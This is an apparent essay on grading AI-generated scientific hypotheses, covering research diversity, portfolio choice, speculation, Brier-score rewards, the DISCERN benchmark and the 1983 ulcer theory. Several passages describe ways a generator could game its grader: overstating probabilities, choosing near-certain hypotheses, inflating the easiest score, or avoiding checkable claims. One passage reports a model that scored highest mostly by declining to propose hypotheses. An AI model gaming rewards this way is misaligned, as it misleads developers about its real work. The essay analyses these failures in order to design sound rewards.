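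Larger groups didn't need the ring either. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1 per cent, the fully connected network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected network took 20. Few fields would accept a delay that long to avoid an error in less than 1 per cent of runs.

The objection limits the result without refuting it. Many improbable hypotheses attract only a few small studies, so they may fall in the range where Zollman's effect occurs. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder searches. But they note that it would be odd to tell scientists to share less data when data are scarce. It would be better to require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory, or to have some researchers keep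 exploring options that look worse. In a related model where agents sometimes try the option they don't currently favour, sharing more can even improve the results. AutoDiscovery's search rule similarly favours branches it has seldom tried.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed. This is the more useful conclusion for graders because it supports keeping a second hypothesis under consideration and doesn't require anyone to hide results.

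### One grader for many laboratories

If many laboratories follow one grader, they may lose this diversity before they get any results. Khosrowi points out that systems that make recommendations can steer research as well as predict it, so even an accurate grader could send all nine agents to the first approach.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a related problem in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. In their model, a research strategy is a list of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. Each team can judge only some of the decisions itself. In each round, it may copy its most successful neighbour, try changing one decision, or ask an AI system, which advises on only some decisions.

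When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the decisions it advised on were fairly independent of the others and the teams relied on it only moderately. Otherwise the teams settled on similar strategies too soon and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations also helped only when the decisions were fairly independent. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions helped much more widely, though by varying amounts.

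Random choice would work well in the nine-agent example. If each agent independently picked the first approach with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, in proportion to the approaches' limits, the community would succeed with probability 0.826 on average, without coordination. The difference from the simulation is probably that both approaches in the example suit every agent equally well, whereas in the simulation a recommendation that is good for one team may clash with another team's methods. A grader that reads only a hypothesis can't tailor its advice to a team.

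The simulation concerns advice on methods, so it is only indirect evidence about graders of hypotheses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers. In that analysis, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. Graders can't be the main cause of this narrowing, because "AI" in the analysis covers far more than systems that rank ideas. Bisht and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data.

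Using several companies' models may not restore much variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers hypothesis-writing tasks in two natural sciences, and the models converged on similar ideas. The researchers also point out that re-ranking only reorders the ideas a model has already produced, so no grader can select an approach the model never proposed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also warns of "cognitive monoculture", but calls for more research on whether AI scientists systematically favour certain types of ideas.

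The problem could grow with the number of agents. King thinks thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem. If the nine-agent example had a thousand agents instead, ten on each of the two approaches would achieve 99.9 per cent of what that approach can deliver, so the other 980 should look for a third.

Šešelja and colleagues argue that scientists can share a standard and still divide the work, because one standard can approve several theories at once. They are replying to Kuhn's worry that a shared standard would send every scientist to the same theory. That problem arises when a grader reports a single winner, or when every laboratory starts at the top of the same list.

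### Why separate scores can't produce a portfolio

A portfolio is a set of hypotheses chosen for how they work together. Suppose a laboratory tests ten hypotheses like B, each with a 15 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption and are true or false together, that chance is only 15 per cent. A grader that scores each hypothesis separately gives both sets the same ten scores.

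This doesn't matter if every success is equally valuable, because the expected number of successes is 1.5 in both cases, but it matters a great deal if one success is enough. The budget method for the plant laboratory assumed that gains add up, which isn't true when one success is enough.

Suppose the laboratory wants to make barley tolerate salt and can try two of three methods. Two of the methods rely on the fungus to pump out sodium, so they will either both work or both fail. The chance that they work is 30 per cent. The third method thickens the roots' outer layer and has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If the laboratory picks the two methods with the highest individual chances, it will try both fungus methods and have a 30 per cent chance that at least one works. Trying one fungus method and the root method would raise that chance to 44 per cent.

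Scoring each method more accurately would not solve this. The second fungus method should rank above the root method if the laboratory has chosen nothing yet and the first fungus method is unavailable, but below it if the laboratory has already chosen the first fungus method. A fixed score, such as an Elo rating, has to put the two in the same order in both cases. A tournament that uses Elo ratings can therefore fill the top of its list with variations on one idea.

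The grader could instead score each candidate by what it would add to the hypotheses already chosen. Once the first fungus method is chosen, the second fungus method adds nothing and the root method adds 14 percentage points. Scoring this way can also combine probable hypotheses with improbable but valuable ones, because the grader can compare another safe result with a first chance at a large discovery.

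Choosing hypotheses one at a time can still miss the best set when their costs differ. Šešelja and colleagues describe a case in which theories T1 and T3 look most promising and T2 slightly less so. T3 would use the whole budget, while T1 and T2 together would fit within it. The best "research package" may then be T1 and T2, even though T3 is individually more promising than T2. If the list is short, a program can compare every set that fits the budget.

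To choose a portfolio for a whole field, a grader would also need to know what other laboratories are doing. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where people would register all AI-generated hypotheses, which could supply part of this information. Some recommender systems already get similar information from publication records. Khosrowi describes one by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans that maps which researchers have worked on which materials and with whom, and can use this to suggest promising hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to think of unaided. However, publication records lag laboratory work by months or years, so they would not show that eight other laboratories had started the same barley experiment last week.

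## What a grader should ask of a hypothesis without support

Whether a laboratory wants one hypothesis or a portfolio, its grader has to judge untested ideas. One suggestion is to replace the single score with three verdicts: whether the proposal's factual statements are true and sourced, whether its stated probability is calibrated, and whether the hypothesis is worth the resources needed to test it. Calibrated means that hypotheses given a 15 per cent chance turn out to be true about 15 per cent of the time. The barley proposal passes the first check. It fails the second because it states no probability, but its author could add one in a few words.

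### When speculation is legitimate

A scientist who asserts that a fungus pumps sodium out of barley roots vouches for the claim, and colleagues can fairly ask how she knows. If she only conjectures it, she vouches for the background facts and for the idea's being worth testing. If the fungus turns out to do nothing, the assertion was wrong, but the conjecture may still have been good. It therefore makes more sense to demand evidence for assertions than for conjectures, but neither should rely on invented studies.

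The philosopher Peter Achinstein wrote a book about such cases, *Speculation: Within and About Science* (2018). In *Scientific Speculation* (2019), a summary of his approach, he describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. In *Speculation*, a review of the book, Schindler describes three attitudes that Achinstein rejects. The conservative one forbids speculation, but even Newton, who claimed to follow it, speculated. The moderate one, which Achinstein associates with Popper, allows speculation if scientists test it, but gives no guidance on when they must do so. The liberal one, associated with Feyerabend, allows any speculation. Achinstein thinks the right standards depend on the aims and knowledge of both the speculator and the evaluator.

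A ban on hypotheses without support would exclude work like James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases. Maxwell assumed that molecules are spherical and exert forces on contact. Achinstein argues in *Scientific Discovery and Maxwell's Kinetic Theory* that Maxwell had no reason to believe these assumptions, but they were still worth considering.

To apply Achinstein's definition, a grader would have to settle what counts as evidence. On the usual definition, the two field surveys are evidence for the barley hypothesis because they make it more probable, so the hypothesis isn't a speculation for anyone who knows about them. Achinstein prefers a stricter definition, under which an explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis must be more likely than not. By that standard, the barley hypothesis probably is a speculation. Schindler objects that whether somebody is speculating shouldn't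 depend on a philosopher's choice of threshold. A grader can avoid the problem by asking for a probability instead of a label.

Another of Schindler's objections matters more in practice. Someone who has never looked at the evidence for man-made climate change would count as speculating about it, when he is just ignorant. A language model can likewise easily offer as a conjecture something that laboratories confirmed years ago. The grader should therefore search the literature before it accepts a hypothesis without support.

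In another review, *Speculation*, Haufe (2019) objects that Achinstein stretches the term "speculation" too far. In 1855 Maxwell used a fluid that he explicitly called imaginary to work out the mathematics of magnetic fields. Achinstein counts this as a special kind of speculation that makes no claim to truth. Haufe seems right that it isn't a speculation at all, and it would be pointless to ask how probable the fluid was. A generator should label toy models and similar devices as such, and a grader should judge them by what people can do with them.

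Achinstein's view is a good reason not to reject a conjecture just because it lacks support. But it gives a grader little help in choosing among conjectures, and Schindler finds the pragmatic standards disappointingly unclear.

### Five questions to ask before the test

Philosophers' criteria for pursuit are easier to use when phrased as questions about a particular hypothesis. If a proposal leaves one of these questions unanswered, it can be revised, which is the advantage of criticism that DiMarco and Khalifa emphasise. Some parts of the answers are matters of fact, which a program can check, and others are matters of value.

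| Question | What a grader can check | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What would we observe if the hypothesis were false? | Whether the proposal names a result, and whether a rival hypothesis predicts the same one | How strong a result should change people's minds |
| What would we learn from each result? | Whether each result would rule something out, and whether earlier work has already settled the matter | How much each answer is worth knowing |
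| What does the first test cost? | Time, materials and equipment, compared with similar experiments | Whether the risks to patients or animals are acceptable |
| Which known result does it conflict with? | Whether the proposal mentions the conflict, and whether its explanation fits the facts | How far to trust the earlier result if experts disagree |
| What would it open up? | Whether each claimed consequence follows from the hypothesis | Which of the consequences matter |

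The first question works best with a specific rival hypothesis in mind. King describes an early robot scientist, Adam, that chose its yeast experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses. In the barley case, one rival is that a thick outer layer on the roots keeps salt out. Killing the fungus should raise the sodium in the leaves if the fungus is responsible, but make no difference if the thick layer is. A test of only whether the plants survive in salty soil would give the same result under both hypotheses.

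King also thinks people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. That is a reason to leave the right-hand column to people for now. Unfortunately, exaggeration is also most rewarding there.

A grader can get round this by not asking for the gain at all. It can calculate how large the gain would have to be for the test to be worth running:

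break-even gain = (cost − (1 − p) × gain if false) / p,

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true. For the plant laboratory's hypothesis B, the new mechanism in barley, this is (3 − 0.85 × 2) / 0.15, or about 9 weeks of work. For hypothesis D, the one about leaf colour, it is about 27 weeks. A plant biologist can then say whether she would give 9 weeks to know the mechanism, or 27 to know that a mineral slightly changes the colour of one strain's leaves. Those questions are much easier than putting a value on a discovery, and no boast in the proposal affects them.

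This method needs accurate probabilities, and the generator could still exploit it by overstating them. If the generator gave D a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.03, the break-even gain would fall to about 3 weeks.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Nobody can tell from one hypothesis whether a probability of 0.15 was right, but a grader can look at a generator's record over many hypotheses. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each forecast receives a loss of

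(r − outcome)²,

where r is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A lower loss is better. If the generator reports 0.15 for B, the loss is 0.7225 if B is true and 0.0225 if it is false.

When the true probability is p, the average loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is zero only when r equals p, so a generator with accurate beliefs does best on average by reporting them honestly. For B, claiming 0.5 instead of reporting honestly would raise the average loss from 0.1275 to 0.25.

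The other term, p(1 − p), causes a problem because it remains even when the forecaster is perfectly honest. It is 0.1275 for a hypothesis with a probability of 0.15, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0196 at 0.98. If the generator chooses its own hypotheses, it can reduce its loss by choosing ones that are nearly certain, so a reward based on the raw Brier score still favours safe hypotheses, though the developer only meant to encourage honesty. It favours absurd ones just as much, since the term is also 0.0196 at a probability of 0.02.

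Scoring each forecast against a reference forecast for the same hypothesis removes this penalty. A separate model first gives its own probability, f, without seeing the generator's. The reward is the reference's loss minus the generator's, which on average comes to

(f − p)² − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) cancels. The generator can't change f, so it still does best by reporting p. In the table, the generator reports honestly each time, and the reference is wrong only about hypothesis B.

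| Hypothesis | Generator's forecast | Generator's average loss | Reference forecast | Reference's average loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of a known result | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The safe hypotheses now earn nothing for being safe, and B earns something because the generator knew more about it than the reference did.

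The reference has to be a real forecast for each hypothesis. If it were fixed at 0.15, restating the known result would score (0.98 − 0.15)², or about 0.69, and the preference for safety would return, stronger than before. A generator could also search for obscure but established facts that the reference model lacks, though giving that model access to the literature would help. The reward should be used only to encourage honest probabilities, because a large gap between two forecasts doesn't make a hypothesis worth testing.

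A calibrated forecast can also be of little use. Suppose that 20 of 100 hypotheses each have a 55 per cent chance of being true and the other 80 each have a 5 per cent chance. Someone who reports 15 per cent for all of them is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier loss of 0.1275, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose between the hypotheses. Someone who can tell the two groups apart, and reports 55 per cent for one and 5 per cent for the other, has an average loss of 0.0875. The Brier score therefore rewards telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, as well as honesty.

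All of this requires outcomes, and a hypothesis in medicine may take ten years to settle, so it is often better to ask for the probability of a particular test result, such as sodium in the leaves at least doubling within six weeks. The laboratory should also test a few hypotheses chosen at random. If it tests only those the grader rates highly, it will never find out whether the low probabilities were right.

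### A benchmark that scores them separately

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 203 tasks that used real biological data. In 22 of the tasks, the model received a dossier of results and could propose a hypothesis to explain them. Each hypothesis got separate scores for evidence fidelity, reasoning and novelty. A model lost credit for evidence fidelity if it presented a correlation as proof of a cause. Reasoning included admitting uncertainty and responding well to critics. To score well for novelty, a model needed a substantive idea and an experiment that could distinguish that idea from other explanations.

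Many dossiers contradicted what the models would have predicted. In one, cells survived without PPAN, a gene that textbooks describe as essential. A good response accepted the measurement and suggested a mechanism, for example that a related gene has the same function. A grader that rewarded only agreement with established knowledge would have given a higher score to a response that dismissed the measurement.

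Of the 94 hypotheses the models submitted, 47 per cent received no credit for novelty and 31 per cent received at least two thirds of the maximum. Scoring evidence fidelity and novelty separately shows differences that an average would hide. Claude Opus 5's hypotheses scored 61 out of 100 for evidence fidelity and 41 for novelty, while Kimi K3's scored 88 and 31. A scientist who wanted ideas and planned to check them herself might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5.

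Huang and colleagues also averaged the three scores, but using that average as a reward could teach a generator to stop proposing hypotheses. A model received partial credit for giving a good reason not to propose one. GPT-6 Astra proposed one hypothesis in 20 eligible tasks and still got the highest average of the eight models on this part of the benchmark, 72.8. Opus 5 proposed 17 in 21 and got 63.0. Declining to guess is sometimes right, but Huang and colleagues point out that Astra declined every time the evidence contradicted its expectations, which doesn't show that it can tell when a hypothesis is justified. The benchmark reports separately how often each model proposes a hypothesis, and a training reward would need to take that into account too.

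In the data-analysis tasks with a hidden problem, models often identified the problem correctly, but in 30 per cent of those cases they got only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions. A grader therefore shouldn't assume that a proposal's stated probability accounts for a weakness just because the proposal mentions it.

A language model applied the scoring rules for hypotheses, but the researchers validated each response. Nobody tested the hypotheses, and the scores don't include the resources a test would require. DISCERN therefore provides useful evidence about the first two verdicts but little about the third.

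### The case against separate verdicts

Adding checks increases the chance of failing a good proposal. If each of three checks wrongly fails one good proposal in ten, and the errors are independent, 27 per cent of good proposals will fail at least one. Current models can also be too strict. In DISCERN, they correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. A failed check should therefore usually send a proposal back with a question. Proposals with invented sources should instead be rejected, because giving a generator a second chance after each fabrication does little to discourage it.

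A critic can also say that three scores give a generator three targets to exploit. Whether this is a problem depends on how the grader combines them. If it averages them, the generator can inflate the easiest one and neglect the rest. If a proposal has to pass every check, the generator must find a way past each one the proposal would otherwise fail. That is harder, but not always much harder, because an attractive proposal with one invented study has to get past only the check on sources. A generator could also pass that check by making hardly any factual statements, so the grader should require some, such as statements identifying the closest earlier study and the strongest result against the hypothesis.

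The hardest objection to answer is that best-of-N selection needs a single ranking, so somebody still has to set the weights. But not all three verdicts need weights. The grader can rank only the hypotheses that are grounded, and it can use the generator's calibration record to correct the probability. If 15 per cent of a generator's "30 per cent" hypotheses turn out to be true, the grader uses 15 per cent. The corrected probability then goes into the estimate of worth, which alone determines the ranking. Somebody still has to judge how much different discoveries are worth, but a single score also depends on that judgement, without showing it.

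Sometimes the extra work isn't worthwhile. A laboratory that screens thousands of similar compounds needs only a good probability estimate and a check for invented data.

### Grading the bacterial theory in 1983

The bacterial theory of ulcers is a useful trial for these questions, as long as the grader uses only what people knew at the time. In June 1983, *The Lancet* published two letters from Perth, Warren and Marshall (1983), in *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis*. Marshall wrote that the bacteria's role in disease "remains unproven" but that they might play a part in peptic ulcers and stomach cancer. The study of 100 patients was complete but unpublished. A proposal from that summer could have read like this:

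> Curved bacteria that live under the stomach's mucus may cause most duodenal ulcers. In our study of 100 patients, we found them in all 13 with duodenal ulcers and in 45 of the other 87. They were rare in stomachs without inflammation. But they may instead settle in tissue that is already damaged. We think there is a 35 per cent chance that they are the main cause. To test this, we would treat patients with a drug that kills the bacteria and see whether their ulcers come back less often.

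**Grounding.** The statements are true, but in 1983 a grader could not have confirmed the counts from published work and should have asked for the laboratory's records. It could have checked the history in Marshall's letter, including the claim that Palmer had not used a silver stain.

**Probability.** The evidence in 1980 favoured the acid theory, as Fleisher notes, so suppose 15 per cent was a reasonable starting probability for the bacterial theory. The new study justified raising it. If the bacteria had nothing to do with duodenal ulcers, the chance of finding them in all 13 patients would have been about 0.52 to the power of 13, or 1 in 5,000. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, but the bacteria might merely settle in inflamed stomachs, which ulcer patients usually have. Suppose the results were three times as probable if the bacteria cause ulcers as if they merely settle there.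 Tripling the starting odds of 0.15/0.85 gives a probability of 35 per cent. The factor of three is a guess, and a grader would have been right to question it.

**What would we observe if the theory were false?** If the bacteria only settle in damaged tissue, killing them should not affect how often ulcers return. The proposal does well here because Marshall had raised this alternative himself in the 1983 letter. The study had also already shown that, in one version of this alternative, the ulcer could not be what attracted the bacteria. Marshall and Warren (1984) reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* that the link between bacteria and inflammation persisted in patients who had no ulcer.

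**What would we learn from each result?** If fewer ulcers returned, doctors might have a cure for a chronic disease. If just as many returned, either the theory was wrong or the drug had failed to clear the infection. A good grader would therefore have asked the proposal to include another biopsy after treatment, to tell which. The biopsy mattered because bismuth, an old ulcer remedy, cleared the bacteria but the infection came back unless patients also took an antibiotic, as Marshall's group found (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*).

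**How much time and work does the first test take?** The study of 100 patients had taken 12 weeks and two extra tissue samples from each person. The next step could be smaller, because the bacteria grew in a few days and the researchers could put existing ulcer drugs on the culture plates. A treatment trial would take far longer, because the researchers would have to wait to see whether patients' ulcers returned.

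**Which known results does it conflict with?** The proposal doesn't mention the two obvious ones. Palmer had found no such bacteria in 1,140 samples, though his choice of stain could explain that. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, in line with the doctors' saying "no acid, no ulcer". The theory can accommodate this if the bacteria make the lining vulnerable and acid then does the damage. The grader should also have noticed that at least 27 of the 100 patients had the bacteria but no ulcer. This means the bacteria could not be enough to cause an ulcer by themselves, and the proposal rightly doesn't claim that they are.

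**What would it make possible if true?** Antibiotic treatment follows directly from the theory. The link to cancer is more speculative and would need its own test.

Suppose the treatment trial takes 100 weeks of work and a negative result would be worth 20. If the probability of success is 35 per cent, a positive result must be worth about 249 weeks, or nearly five years of one person's time, for the trial to break even. At 5 per cent, it must be worth about 31 years. Few people would hesitate to spend even 31 years of work on a likely cure for most duodenal ulcers, so the trial was worth running even if the estimate of 35 per cent was far too high. The proposal deserved a good grade for pursuit and a request to address the two conflicts, but it did not yet justify changing anyone's treatment.

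Human reviewers found this difficult. Van Der Weyden and colleagues report that an Australian conference rejected an abstract on the study, and that the editor of *The Lancet* struggled to find reviewers who agreed that the full paper was important. The editorial that eventually accompanied the paper handled the matter well by calling the work "very important indeed" if the theory of cause and effect proved valid. This judged the work's value without judging how likely the theory was to be true.

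### From brainstorming to reporting

The right balance between support and promise depends on what will happen next. Suppose a grader scores both from 0 to 1, where promise covers how valuable the hypothesis would be if true and how easily people can test it, but not how probable it is. In this illustration, the bacterial theory scores 0.35 for support and 0.9 for promise. A safer proposal, that a slightly higher dose of an acid-reducing drug would heal a few more ulcers, scores 0.9 for support and 0.3 for promise. A weighted average of these scores is cruder than the decision model, but it shows the effect of changing the weights.

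| Stage | Weight on support | Weight on promise | Bacterial theory | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Funding a test | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reporting a result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

In brainstorming, a bad idea wastes a few minutes, so a grader should give little weight to support. When Marshall first looked into the bacteria in 1981, he had the records of 25 patients who carried them. Nine had ulcers, and the patients showed no consistent clinical pattern. These records would not have persuaded anyone, but they were enough to justify reading the literature and collecting more samples.

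Tests use up money and patients' goodwill, so a grader deciding whether to test a hypothesis should give real weight to the probability that it is true. The grader should use the decision model for this if it has the figures, because a weighted average can approve a very exciting hypothesis that has almost no chance of being true.

When scientists report a result, other people may act on it. A claim's importance is no reason to believe it, and it makes a mistake more harmful. Promise still has a small weight in the table only because editors must choose which sound results to publish. Grounding has no weight at any stage because an invented study should disqualify a proposal from the start.

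One paper can contain claims at different stages. In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported that 55 of 57 samples with the bacteria showed inflammation, and their data supported the association they claimed. They also wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, but that they believed the bacteria were probably involved in ulcers. A grader should use the reporting weights for the association and the funding weights for the conjecture about ulcers. If it held the whole paper to the standard for reported results, it would mark down a sound study for including a conjecture.
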